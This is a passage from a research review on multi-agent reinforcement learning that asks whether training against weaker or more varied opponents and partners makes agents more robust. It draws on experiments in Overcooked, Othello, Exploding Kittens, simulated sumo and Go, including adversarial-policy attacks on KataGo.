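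Zhang and colleagues tested whether more data could make training against the weakest tree search as effective as self-play. They repeated some of the moves from those games until there were as many as in self-play. The resulting model was noticeably worse than one trained on the original moves. When they instead matched the numbers of good and bad moves separately, the win rate fell by a further 3 per cent. Repeating moves adds no new positions, so the advantage of self-play probably came more from what happened in the games than from the amount or balance of the data.

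Strong players were more useful as examples than as opponents. In another experiment, two equally strong tree-search programs played each other and the model learned to imitate their successful moves. This significantly improved its win rate, and copying programs limited to 5 simulations worked best. Programs much stronger than the model were less useful to copy, perhaps because their strategies were too different from its own. Adding self-play afterward raised the model's win rate against the 1,000-simulation program by another 2.4 percentage points.

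### An experiment that could settle the question

In most of these comparisons, the opponents differ in kind as well as strength. A random program and a language model differ in more than skill. So do the opponents in Patwa's Big 2 experiment (the current self, old checkpoints and a hand-written player), where training against the current self also worked best. The six tree-search programs come closest to testing strength alone, since they differ only in the number of simulations. But all six were stronger than the learner, so comparing them can't show whether a somewhat weaker opponent of the same kind would have been better than an equal one.

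A better experiment would use one type of opponent with adjustable strength, and give every learner the same algorithm and the same number of games. Five groups of learners would face opponents that they beat 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively. The experimenters would have to keep adjusting the opponents as the learners improved, because an opponent that starts as an equal soon becomes weak. Afterwards, every learner would play the same unfamiliar opponents, and then a new attacker trained specifically against that learner.

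If the variance argument is right, the group winning half its games should learn fastest, with the 30 and 70 per cent groups close behind. Detecting differences that small would take many training runs. If the minimax argument is a better guide to training, the learners that usually lost should be the hardest to exploit, even if they did worse on average against ordinary opponents. If the 70 or 90 per cent group did best on either test, that would be the most direct evidence yet for training against weaker opponents.

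The experimenters would also have to decide whether to give each learner the same number of games or the same amount of computing. A search with 1,000 simulations per move takes about 200 times as much computing as one with 5, so equal games would favour strong opponents and equal computing would favour weak ones. Changing the number of simulations may change how varied the opponent's play is, so the experimenters should record how many different positions each learner meets.

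## Is it weakness or variety that helps?

A pool that includes weaker opponents is usually more varied too. An early checkpoint loses more often than a late one, but it also plays differently, so a learner that improves by playing against it could be benefiting from the weakness or the variety. If weakness helps, designers should keep some opponents weak, but if variety helps, they could train strong opponents that play in different ways and spend fewer games on opponents the learner already beats.

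### Fictitious Co-Play

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the cooperative game Overcooked with strangers. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for every soup they deliver. Agents trained by self-play tend to do badly with other partners because they rely on habits that only their copies share, like the Overcooked agent described earlier that needed its partner to move clockwise.

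The method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. First, 32 agents learn by self-play from different random starting points, so that they can settle on different habits. The training program saves three checkpoints of each agent: one before any training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end. The learner then trains with all 96 frozen checkpoints as partners, each equally likely to appear. The older checkpoints represent less skilled cooks, whereas fictitious self-play uses them to prevent cycling.

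Strouse and colleagues tried two changes to the pool: keeping only the 32 fully trained partners, and varying the partners' neural networks so that only some had a memory and some were much wider than others. The table shows average deliveries per game with three kinds of partner that the learner had not trained with.

| Training pool | With a model of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
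|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final checkpoints only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All checkpoints, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Final checkpoints only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, the learner made less than half as many deliveries with the model of human play, and almost none with untrained agents. Varying the networks recovered about 40 per cent of the loss with the first two kinds of partner and 29 per cent with the third.

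In a study with 114 participants, human-agent teams also delivered significantly more soup when the agent had trained with all the checkpoints than when it had trained with only the final ones. Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to one trained with a model of human play.

However, removing the checkpoints takes out the weaker partners, makes the pool less varied, and shrinks it from 96 to 32, all at once. The varied networks are a partial control, because they make partners differ without adding early checkpoints or enlarging the pool. So variety seems to explain some of the benefit, although a narrow network without a memory may also be a weaker partner. The rest of the benefit could come from weakness, or from a kind of variety that changing the networks doesn't produce.

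In the human games, people spent much of their time standing still. Self-play agents rarely encounter this in training, but Fictitious Co-Play agents do. The early checkpoints may have helped by teaching the learner to work around a partner who doesn't move. A skilled partner programmed to stand still now and then might have taught it the same thing.

The experiment has two further limits. A third of the training pool consisted of untrained agents, so the score of 8.6 with other untrained agents is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar behaviour. The experiment also used partners rather than adversaries, so it can't show that easy opponents are useful in a competitive game. A weak partner makes the learner's task harder, because the learner has to do more of the cooking, whereas a weak adversary makes it easier.

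### Later work with partners

More recently, *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding weaker checkpoints to the training partners made no clear difference in any of four cooperative games. Some learners trained with four finished self-play agents, and others with the same four plus two earlier checkpoints of each. The test partners were hand-written programs with distinct strategies, such as a cook who only loads onions into the pot. In Overcooked, the average reward was 63 without the earlier checkpoints and 41 with them, but results varied so much between the five runs that the gap means little.

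Teiletche and colleagues explain that the checkpoints followed the same strategies as the finished agents and differed only in skill. In one game, two agents had to meet at any of four landmarks. Each self-play agent mostly favoured one landmark, and a group of four agents covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. If an agent always goes north, an early checkpoint of it probably goes north too, but less skilfully.

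The two experiments are compatible if early checkpoints prepare a learner for differences in skill but not for strategies that no agent in the pool uses. Strouse and colleagues used 32 training runs to supply different strategies, and some of their test partners were unskilled. Teiletche and colleagues used four runs, and their test partners differed mainly in strategy.

PopGen creates variety by having a language model describe different ways to play, then write each one as a program. Learners trained with four of these programs had the highest average reward in all four games, and also the highest reward with their worst partner. Part of this advantage over the checkpoint pools may come from PopGen's sampling rule, which more often picks partners the learner does badly with.

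A second experiment avoids that problem. Every pool had eight partners, but the number of distinct programs ranged from one to eight, with copies making up the rest. With one or two distinct programs, every learner failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average reward with the worst partner was well above zero, reaching 39 in the best case. This is good evidence for variety, since pool size and the amount of training stayed the same, although the researchers did not match the programs for skill.

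*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds variety in another way, by training a generative model of partners. The model learns to compress a player's behaviour in recorded games into a short list of numbers and to reproduce the behaviour from that list. Random lists of numbers then produce new partners, including blends of old ones, so the learner can meet a different partner in every game. In tests with people, this method improved on Fictitious Co-Play and two other ways of building a pool, even when the model had learned only from the agents in those pools. The gain probably came from filling the gaps between existing partners, although a blend of two skilled partners may be less skilled than either.

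Making partners weaker by adding randomness has worked less well. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), a learner trained by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens. When the researchers also made its partner's play half random, the learner's average score in five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suggest that combining random partners with changing kitchens may need larger networks and longer training.

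Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, had more success combining varied kitchens with varied partners. They used early, middle and late checkpoints of six self-play agents, and trained the learner to predict what would happen next in the kitchen. In games with 73 people, the learner did better than agents trained by five other methods.

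This learner had apparently learned to judge its partner's skill. A simple classifier could predict from the learner's internal state, better than chance, whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In one kitchen, the learner put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained. With a less trained partner, it was more likely to use a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get made. Training with partners of varied skill can therefore teach a learner to adapt, but the study has no comparison without the earlier checkpoints, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

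Limiting partners can make them more varied. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) trains agents with partners whose limits on perception and movement are modelled on those of people. These agents matched the strongest alternatives when paired with other agents. They also kept their performance when the test partners came from a different procedure, whereas Fictitious Co-Play agents got worse. The researchers have not yet tested them with people. *ConventionPlay* (2026) instead limits how many shared habits, or conventions, a partner can adopt. Its learners outperformed others only with partners that adapt, because they had learned to find out what a partner could do.

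### Varied adversaries without deliberate weakness

Evidence from adversaries is more relevant to competitive training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) asked whether training against several adversaries makes a simulated robot more robust than training against one. As in RARL, each adversary is rewarded for disturbing the robot.

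To explain the problem, they use the example of a robot that has to walk east in a wind. Suppose the only adversary always blows from the north with a force of 1. The robot learns to push back with a force of 1 and walks steadily. If the wind then comes from the south, the robot still pushes north, and the combined force on it is 2. Had it trained with two adversaries, one blowing from each side, always pushing in the same direction would have failed half the time, so it would have had to learn to check the wind first.

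A single adversary that picks a random direction at every step is no substitute. Over 100 steps, its pushes mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net push of about 10, compared with 100 for a steady wind. The learner could do well against it without learning to handle a steady wind.

The method, called RAP, trains n adversaries alongside the learner and draws one at random for each game. In the notation used earlier, its objective is

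max over π, min over σ₁, …, σₙ, of (1/n) × [u(π, σ₁) + … + u(π, σₙ)].

The adversaries differ because they start from different random networks and learn from different games, not because this formula rewards them for being different. If the learner specialises too much against one of them, another can gain by attacking differently.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP on three simulated robots. Training against one adversary did not consistently make them more robust, and new adversaries could easily exploit them. Training against a population of adversaries made them more robust to new adversaries and to changes in mass and friction.

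This supports the variety explanation, since the designer didn't deliberately weaken the adversaries. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Each adversary learns only from its own games, so in a population of five, each gets about a fifth of the training a single adversary would get, and may be weaker as a result. Vinitsky and colleagues treated this as a drawback and predicted it would limit the benefit of very large populations.

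The evidence from *Alpha-Kitten* is weaker. In the recipe that did best against outside opponents, nearly 60 per cent of late training games were against fixed opponents with very different styles. *Alpha-Kitten* attributes the recipe's robustness to these opponents, but the researchers did not test this by varying the share of games played against them.

### Weak and varied opponents in Othello

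*Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) added weak opponents to competitive evolution in the board game Othello. Each player scored positions using 64 weights, one for each square, and chose the move that led to the best score. The weak opponents had random weights, so each followed a consistent but usually mediocre strategy rather than moving at random. The algorithm drew new weak opponents in every generation.

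The researchers compared five methods, with 120 runs of each and a million games per run. Players' opponents came from their own population in some methods and from a second population in others. In the hybrid methods, players played half their games against random players. The table shows how the trained players did against new random players and in a tournament against players from the other methods.

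| Training opponents | Score against random players | Score in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Random players only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Second population and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Own population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Own population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Second population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Adding random players improved both kinds of evolution on both measures, including against the strong players in the tournament. Jaśkowski and colleagues found this puzzling, because the random players should have been too weak to challenge players that had evolved for many generations. They suggest that the random players may have prevented forgetting. But players that trained only against random players did poorly against strong opponents, though they did well against mediocre ones.

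The random players were both weak and varied, so this experiment can't show which quality helped. Members of the same group later measured opponents' difficulty and behavioural diversity separately in Othello. They found a trade-off between the two and concluded that diversity was essential for doing well against unfamiliar opponents. However, they measured both qualities as they arose during evolution instead of setting them independently, so another difference between the methods might explain the pattern.

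A mathematical proof also shows that variety can fail if every opponent is weak. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, analyse a game with n rounds. In each round, one player sets one of two challenges and the other responds. They swap roles only if the response is wrong, and whoever is the responder at the end wins.

Suppose a learner has mastered the last 20 rounds but makes a mistake just before them. It becomes the challenger, but it gets the better role back as soon as its opponent makes a mistake, and then keeps it. An opponent that responds at random is wrong half the time, so it gets through 20 rounds without a mistake only about once in a million games. The learner therefore almost never loses because of its mistake, and training on its results does little to correct it.

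Benford and Lehre prove that an evolutionary algorithm that uses only random opponents almost certainly needs a number of games that grows exponentially with n. An algorithm whose players compete with one another needs only about n² games, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also tested adding random moves at positions where the population had not yet settled on an answer, which cut the average number of games needed from 106,000 to 55,000 in one set of experiments. Variety therefore sped up learning in this game, but learning was only practical against opponents that also improved.

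### Measuring variety

An experimenter has to measure both variety and weakness to separate their effects. A common measure of variety is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that different agents give to each action in the same situation. It is the entropy of the agents' average policy minus the average entropy of their individual policies.

Suppose one cook always goes left and another always goes up. Each cook's policy has an entropy of 0, but their average policy is an even mixture with an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 1. If both cooks instead toss a coin to choose between left and up, their average policy is the same, but each cook's own entropy is now 1 bit, so the divergence is 0. By this measure, a group of identical random players has no variety.

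A high divergence doesn't guarantee a good training pool. Zhang and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.30 for their own cooking partners, 0.31 for a Fictitious Co-Play pool, and 0.43 for a pool designed to contain incompatible habits. Their learner still did best with people, but that may be because it trained in varied kitchens and was also trained in prediction.

Some differences between partners don't matter. If two cooks walk different routes but both only carry onions, the learner should respond to them in the same way. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) shows that partners with only superficial differences do not produce a robust learner. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) therefore looks for the smallest set of strategies that includes a best response to every possible partner.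 Under this approach, two partners add useful variety only if the learner should respond to them differently.

It also matters whether each partner has a style of its own. Six cooks can make six different dishes whether each has a specialty or chooses at random, but only cooks with specialties require the learner to adapt to particular preferences. In *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul measured this specialisation separately from the group's overall diversity. They found that learners were less robust when their partners were unspecialised, or when those partners could cooperate only with agents they had trained with.

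Rewarding variety can also reduce skill. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, a moderate reward for being different made partners more varied. A reward ten times as large added no further variety and made them worse at the game. An experimenter who just increased this reward would be testing weakness and variety together.

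### A two-by-two comparison

*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares pools of 15, 30 and 45 partners with the same amount of training, and finds that larger pools better prepare a learner for unfamiliar partners. In a separate test, choosing partners from only part of the range of possible behaviours made the learner less adaptable. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) separately varies the difficulty of opponents and the size of the pool for language models solving mathematics problems. Moving gradually towards harder opponents gave a score of 0.878, while favouring the hardest gave 0.861, a small difference. Neither study varied weakness and variety together.

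An experiment that did so would need four pools of the same size:

| | Similar opponents | Different opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Fully trained agents with one style | Fully trained agents with several styles |
| Weak | Half-trained agents with that style | Half-trained agents with those styles |

The tools for this experiment already exist. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes a pool of 16 partners that vary in style because of a reward for being different, and in skill because they come from different checkpoints. The experimenters would have to check that the two strong pools were equally strong and the two weak pools equally weak, for example by playing them all against the same reference opponents. They would also have to check that the weak opponents in the right-hand column were as varied as the strong ones. The game should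 be competitive, so that weaker opponents make the learner's task easier.

Suppose the learners' win rates against unfamiliar opponents were 50 per cent after training with strong, similar opponents, 52 per cent with weak, similar ones, 65 per cent with strong, varied ones and 67 per cent with weak, varied ones. Variety would then add 15 percentage points at either strength, and weakness only 2. If the win rate after training with weak, varied opponents were 80 per cent, weakness would add 2 points among similar opponents but 15 among varied ones, so it would help mainly when combined with variety. The experimenters should report results against weak and strong test opponents separately, since the Othello players that did best against one group did poorly against the other. They should also train a new attacker against each learner.

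The experiment would be more useful with two more pools, one mixing skill levels within a single style and the other mixing them across several styles. Designers usually mix weak and strong opponents rather than training a learner only against weak ones, and the mixture might help even if neither kind does much alone. If the single-style mixture did better than both of the single-style pools in the table, the benefit would have to come from the range of skill, because neither weakness alone nor a variety of styles could explain it.

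## Robust against whom?

As the Othello results showed, an agent can be robust against one group of opponents and not another. Researchers have tested their agents in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement about whether training against weaker opponents makes agents more robust.

### The Exploding Kittens league

The clearest recent example comes from *Alpha-Kitten*, which trains agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens. Two players draw from a pile of 35 cards, one of which is an Exploding Kitten. A player who draws it loses unless they hold a Defuse card. Other cards let a player avoid drawing, look at upcoming cards or make the opponent take extra turns. Luck matters a lot, and neither player can see the other's hand.

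Two of the five training recipes, A and A-plus, differ in one setting. In both, the agent first learns to copy six teachers, then plays 1.25 million games against a pool of opponents. The pool starts with 30 fixed opponents, including the teachers, a rule-based bot and a player that moves at random. The training program adds a checkpoint of the agent every 10,000 games, so by the end the checkpoints outnumber the fixed opponents by about four to one.

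Recipe A always draws opponents from the whole pool, mostly favouring even matches. A-plus draws from the fixed opponents alone 40 per cent of the time and from the whole pool otherwise. Near the end, about 58 per cent of its games were against fixed opponents, which implies that about 30 per cent of its whole-pool draws also picked one (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58). Nobody recorded the share for recipe A, but a similar recipe without the 40 per cent minimum ended at about 30 per cent.

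The best 20 agents from all five recipes then met in a playoff. Five came from recipe A and three from A-plus. The table shows how these eight agents did in the playoff and against outside opponents, including two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B.

| Test | Recipe A | Recipe A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' wins against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Agents' wins against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
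| Agents' wins against the rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Agents' average playoff rank (1 is best, 20 is worst) | 14.0 | 17.7 |

Agents that played more training games against fixed opponents did better against every outside opponent but worse against other trained agents. *Alpha-Kitten* suggests, but does not test, that agents that mostly play their own checkpoints learn to beat strong players with a similar style, while playing fixed opponents helps them learn to handle unfamiliar play.

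Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The random player and the bot were in both training pools, so the language models were the only new opponents outside the playoff. But in the playoff, each A-plus agent played 17 of its 19 matches against agents from other recipes, which it had never met in training. The language models were much weaker than these agents. Qwen won 50 per cent of its games against the random player, and Gemma won 66 per cent. A-plus therefore seems to have produced agents that were better against weak unfamiliar opponents and slightly worse against strong ones.

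The loss in the playoff was smaller than the ranks suggest. Recipe A's agents won 6.2 of their 19 matches on average, and A-plus's won 5.0, with each match going to the agent that won more than half of 2,000 games. An agent can also be strong against both the other agents in the playoff and the language models. The playoff champion, which came from a third recipe with no minimum share of fixed opponents, won all 19 matches and beat the language models in 92.2 per cent of games. That is statistically indistinguishable from the 92.5 to 92.8 per cent for the A-plus agents.

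A-plus agents also probably did not benefit from having easier opponents. In the last tenth of training, the A-plus learner won 79.5 per cent of its games and the recipe A learner won 81.6 per cent, so A-plus's opponents were no easier on average. Old checkpoints are usually weaker than the learner too, so A-plus largely replaced one kind of weak opponent with another. This suggests that any benefit came from differences in style. But the fixed opponents differed from the checkpoints in both style and strength, and two pools with the same average difficulty can contain very different mixtures of easy and hard opponents.

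Each recipe was trained with only one random seed, so all three A-plus agents are checkpoints from one run and all five recipe A agents are checkpoints from another. The A-plus agents played 1,200 games against the language models and the A agents played 2,000, so luck in the test games is unlikely to explain the gap between 7.3 and 14.8 per cent. Luck in training might explain it, and only repeated training runs could rule that out.

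### Attackers trained against a frozen agent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested what happens when an opponent tries to exploit a particular agent's flaws, which the language models weren't doing. They attacked the simulated humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had trained for sumo and other physical games. These agents had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, so they already had plenty of practice against weaker opponents.

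Each attacker earned a reward only for winning and trained for 20 million time steps against a frozen agent. The agents had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, so the attackers needed less than 3 per cent as much training.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86 per cent. The attacker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

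To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the attacker, but it got worse against the ordinary blocker, which beat it in 78 per cent of games. The attacker had been winning by adopting body positions that made the runner's neural network choose bad movements.

Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the agents' losses to an attacker. Opponents that moved at random, or didn't move at all, won less than 1 per cent of games in the running game and in sumo, though they won 30 to 50 per cent in a penalty shootout. An agent can therefore beat random opponents almost every time and still lose most of its games to an attacker. This makes the results against the random player in Exploding Kittens poor evidence of resistance to attack.

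The attack's success varied with the victim and the type of body. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the match, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This worked very well against one wrestler, but against two others it did worse than an ordinary opponent. Attacks on sumo ants did poorly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what the agent observes. An attacker with a humanoid body could manipulate 24 observed values through its joints, compared with 15 for an ant.

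Training the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10 per cent but caused the forgetting described earlier. Training it against either the attacker or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game, mostly prevented this, although the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48 per cent in the same comparison. After either kind of retraining, new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them. The retraining had apparently removed one weakness, since the attackers now had to make physical contact.

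### Larger populations of opponents

If retraining fails because the learner meets too few kinds of attack, a larger population of opponents might help. Czempin and Gleave tested this in two simple games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. Their opponents shared a design and objective and differed only in their random initial weights. Each opponent trained for as long as the learner did, so the opponents did not have to split one training budget.

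In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Learners trained by self-play for 25 million time steps, and an attacker needed fewer than 15 million time steps on average to start beating them. Against learners that had trained with 80 opponents, the attacker needed almost twice as long. Training with 20, 40 or 60 opponents generally gave smaller gains, though the results were noisy.

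Training the 80 opponents made the defence take about 80 times as much computation as self-play, but less than doubled the computation needed for an attack. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile, because a defender may have much more computing power than an attacker, or may be able to limit how often the attacker plays against the agent.

The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the real target. The attack didn't work until the researchers added a channel through which players could send 50 different messages. The messages had no effect on the game, so a perfect player would ignore them, but they gave the attacker a way to confuse the learner. Training against two opponents made the learner much more robust than self-play did, and using 4, 8 or 16 didn't clearly improve it further. Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies,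 which may be why two opponents were enough.

These results support training against more opponents, but not against weaker ones, because the method neither weakened the opponents nor used early checkpoints. The Laser Tag results also depended on how long the attackers trained. With further training, attackers on average beat the learners from the population method, while their results against self-play learners got worse. That decline may have occurred because training against self-play learners was less stable, so it may not mean that those learners were safer.

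### Go programs and their attackers

Go programs that learn by self-play practise against an equal and become far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that they can still have serious weaknesses. Its attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and learned to exploit the way KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against one version of KataGo.

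This attacker is weak on average and loses to human amateurs, but it is very dangerous to KataGo. Adding ordinary beginners to the training pool wouldn't necessarily have prepared KataGo for it, because few beginners would play its strategy well enough to expose the flaw.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 1 in 1,250, from positions typical of the attack. This gradually made KataGo immune to the original attacker. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again, although each gain in its win rate took more computing than before. The researchers thought that giving KataGo much more of this training might eventually make attacks require an impractical amount of computing.

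*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this training. The original attacker never beat the defended program. Training the attacker further brought its win rate back up from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defence.

They also tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved program. The final program could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. It kept those skills because its training data still included games from every round, which had much the same effect as playing against a pool of old opponents.

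This did not protect it from new attackers. The last attacker in the series won 42 per cent of games even when the program used a very large search of 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing, won 81 per cent when the program used 512 simulations. At 4,096 simulations that attacker won only 4 per cent, so the defence had made some attacks considerably harder.

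Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and can defend against all of them in much the same way, but the program had learned to stop only particular versions. In this case, training against old attackers did not produce a general defense against this kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues are more hopeful about training against a much larger collection of attacks, because defending against each fixed attack takes little computing. The difficulty is finding enough attacks. In their experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

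They also trained a version of KataGo by self-play with a vision transformer in place of its usual type of neural network. An adapted attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games, so the usual type of network is probably not the cause of the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way gives the learner little incentive to explore. If they are right, the remedy would be to train against opponents that choose moves differently, and it is not clear that those opponents should also be weaker.

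### Adversaries with limited control

Some recent defences do use weaker adversaries, in the sense of adversaries with less power. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker that only partly controls the learner's opponent, as a hijacker might. At each step, the opponent follows the attacker's policy σ′ with probability ε and its normal policy σ otherwise:

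σ_mixed = (1 − ε)σ + εσ′.

The attacker has no control at ε = 0 and full control at ε = 1. If the learner's reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the attacker can reduce the learner's total discounted reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much.

With γ = 0.9, the total reward can't exceed 10, and an attacker with 1 per cent control can remove at most 2. With γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100, but the formula limits the loss only to 200, which is more than the agent could lose anyway. The formula describes the worst case, but it suggests why even slight control may be dangerous in a long game, where the attacker has many chances to do harm.

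Liu and colleagues train the learner and attacker together but update them at different speeds, so that the learner improves its worst-case result instead of overfitting to one attacker. They prove that their method reaches the most robust policy for a chosen limit, ε, on the attacker's control. In simulated sumo and a very small version of poker, the method was more stable than self-play and fictitious play and produced more robust learners. They define exploitability in terms of ε, so the guarantee doesn't extend to attackers with more control.

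Many defences work only in certain kinds of game. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that simple retraining gave poor protection in games with several parties, and that a stronger defence was designed for two-player zero-sum contests. Lauffer and colleagues introduced their rationality requirement for cooperative games.

### Adversaries of unknown type

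A defender may not know how much harm an adversary intends. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) studies this problem in teams where one member may malfunction or come under an attacker's control. The other members don't know which member it is or what the adversary wants. A team that always prepares for the worst may respond badly to a milder problem.

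Their method, BATPAL, grades adversaries by severity:

severity = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min).

V_max is the reward of a fully cooperative team, V is the team's reward when the adversary controls one member, and V_min is the lowest reward that any adversary controlling that member could cause. If the team normally scores 100 and the worst adversary reduces this to 20, an adversary that reduces it to 60 has a severity of 0.5.

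In the main experiments, BATPAL divides severity into four equal bands and trains an adversary for each. Each adversary tries to do as much harm as possible to the team being trained, but the harm it would do to the original team has to stay within its band. The milder adversaries are therefore weaker because their harm is limited, not because they are less skilled. The team also plays some games with no adversary. A separate network uses what happens in the game to estimate which member is compromised and how severely, and the team uses this estimate to choose its actions. The method is Bayesian because the team starts with a set of possibilities and revises their probabilities as evidence comes in.

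Kazari and Dán prove a limit on regret that shows why grading could help. If the team can observe everything and uses the best worst-case strategy for band k out of K, its regret against any adversary in that band is at most k(V_max − V_min)/K. In the example above, the limit is 20 points for the mildest of four bands, compared with 80 points if a single band covered every adversary.

They compared BATPAL with three other defences on several cooperative tasks. The most useful comparison is with EIR-MAPPO, which also estimates which member is compromised but trains only against a worst-case adversary. The table shows their scores with no adversary and with an unfamiliar adversary that tried to minimise the team's reward. Scores are win rates for the two StarCraft tasks and rewards for the other two, and higher is better.

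| Task | No adversary: worst-case training | No adversary: graded training | Harmful adversary: worst-case training | Harmful adversary: graded training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting food | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Covering landmarks | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| StarCraft, team of 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| StarCraft, team of 10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Graded training did better in every case, and also against two other unfamiliar adversaries that tried to do harm while behaving more normally. This is some of the best evidence that training against milder adversaries as well as the worst one can improve a learner's response to adversaries it has not met. It isn't clear that each team faced an attacker trained specifically against it, so the results are stronger evidence about unfamiliar adversaries than about exploitability.

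The adversaries may have helped because they were varied rather than because they were mild. Kazari and Dán prove that two adversaries with different severities must also behave differently, so grading them by severity makes them more varied. In the five-member StarCraft task, training against four fixed adversaries that differed in severity and in how easy they were to detect gave a win rate of 42 per cent against the harmful adversary, compared with 72 per cent for BATPAL. Removing BATPAL's estimate of the adversary's type reduced its win rate to 33 per cent. The team apparently also needed adversaries that kept adapting and a way to work out which kind it was facing.

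In the ten-member StarCraft task, Kazari and Dán also trained a team to withstand attacks on three members at once. When the most harmful adversary controlled three members, that team and teams trained with two other methods won none of their test games.

### Which tests have weaker opponents improved?

The evidence of a benefit is most consistent when agents are tested with weak players they did not meet in training. Adding weak opponents or partners to training improved results against such players in Exploding Kittens and Othello, and with untrained partners in Overcooked. In Othello and Overcooked, however, the test players came from the same source as some of the training players, so the tests partly repeated the training. The language models in Exploding Kittens are a better test because neither training pool contained anything like them.

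Results against strong, unfamiliar opponents are mixed. Adding random players helped in the Othello tournament, but the A-plus agents did slightly worse than recipe A's in the Exploding Kittens playoff. One difference is that the Othello players had otherwise trained only against players evolving alongside them, while recipe A's pool already included many weak opponents. Adding a few weak opponents may help more when the pool has none than when it already has many, but no experiment has tested this by varying their share in steps.

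Researchers have rarely tested whether training against weaker opponents makes a learner harder for a trained attacker to exploit. On this test, QARL gave only a small advantage over training with no adversary, and adding past versions of the learner to the pool in FootsiesGym gave no significant advantage over plain self-play. The population experiments and the work on Go added full-strength opponents or dedicated attackers, so they don't isolate the effect of weaker opponents. Researchers could test this directly by training learners against two pools that differ only in whether they include weaker opponents, then training new attackers against each group of learners.

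The Exploding Kittens agents would be convenient to test first because their checkpoints are public. Someone could freeze agents from recipes A and A-plus and train attackers against each. An attacker given three per cent as much training as the agents would play 37,500 games, though it might need more because the game involves so much luck. The experimenters should report the attackers' results throughout training, not just at the end, because in Laser Tag the method that looked more robust early on looked less robust after the attackers trained for longer.
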